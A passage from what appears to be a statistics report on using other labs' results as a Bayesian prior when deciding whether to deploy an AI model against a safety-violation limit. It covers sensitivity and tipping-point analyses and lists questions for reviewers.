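| Sources excluded | Lab E, 110 in 200, with the reason and the evidence for it |
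| Conversions | Each lab's reported and converted rates, with the judge's error rates |
| Prior on tau | Fixed at 0.5, with results for 0.25 and 1 |
| MAP prior and vague component | Beta(4, 16) and Beta(1, 1) |
| Effective sample size | 20 items (a + b) |
| Vague weight before and after the test | 0.20 and 0.13 |
| Result with borrowing | Estimate 29%; chance of exceeding the limit 5% |
| Result without borrowing | Estimate 33%; chance of exceeding the limit 18% |
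| Each source left out | Labs' average between 16.7% and 18.3%; prior worth about 19 items |
| Vague weight at which the decision changes | 0.54 |
| Error rates | The needless holds and false clearances calculated before the test |
| Materials | Dated plan, code, software version and seeds |

The team would deploy the model under its rule, but it states in the report that this decision depends on the other labs' results. Based on the 40 items alone, the team would not deploy the model.

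The analyst finds the vague weight at which the decision changes by repeating the calculation with different values of w until the chance of exceeding the limit reaches 9%. Weru and colleagues describe a similar "tipping point" analysis for a treatment tested in adolescents. The analysts looked for the smallest weight on the adult results that would show a benefit, then asked whether it was reasonable to trust the adult results that much. Here, the decision to deploy holds for any vague weight up to 0.54. With 14 violations, it would change at 0.22, barely above the chosen 0.2, and the team would have little basis for deploying.

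Leaving out any one of labs A to D makes little difference, but putting lab E back reduces the prior's effective sample size to only about 5 items and raises the chance of exceeding the limit above 10%. The team would then hold the model back, so its reason for excluding lab E deserves more scrutiny than anything else in the report.

The spondylitis trial shows why readers need all of these versions. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* reanalyzed the trial and found that the new patients alone gave a 95.9% probability that the drug worked, below the required 97.5%. Adding all eight earlier placebo groups raised the probability to 99.4% and left the estimated benefit almost the same, at about 33 percentage points. Using only the one earlier group that gave the trial its best chance of success raised the estimate to 44 points, but the probability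 was 99.8%, so close to 99.4% that a reader who saw only that figure wouldn't notice the selection.

### Questions for a reviewer

- Can the team show a dated plan, written before the target test, that contains the full prior, the decision rule and the number of items?
- Would the team have made the same decision from its own items? If not, how much of the evidence came from other labs?
- How often would this procedure clear a model just above the limit, and did the simulation include judge errors and related items?
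- Which sources did the team find and leave out, and does putting any of them back change the decision?
- Do the sources share a judge or test items with one another, or with the target test?
- Has anyone read a sample of transcripts from every source, including answers that the judge scored as safe?
- Does w in the report mean the weight on the vague component or on the MAP prior? Would the team have defended the weight at which its decision changes before it saw the result?
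- Can someone outside the team run the code on the published counts and get the same answer?
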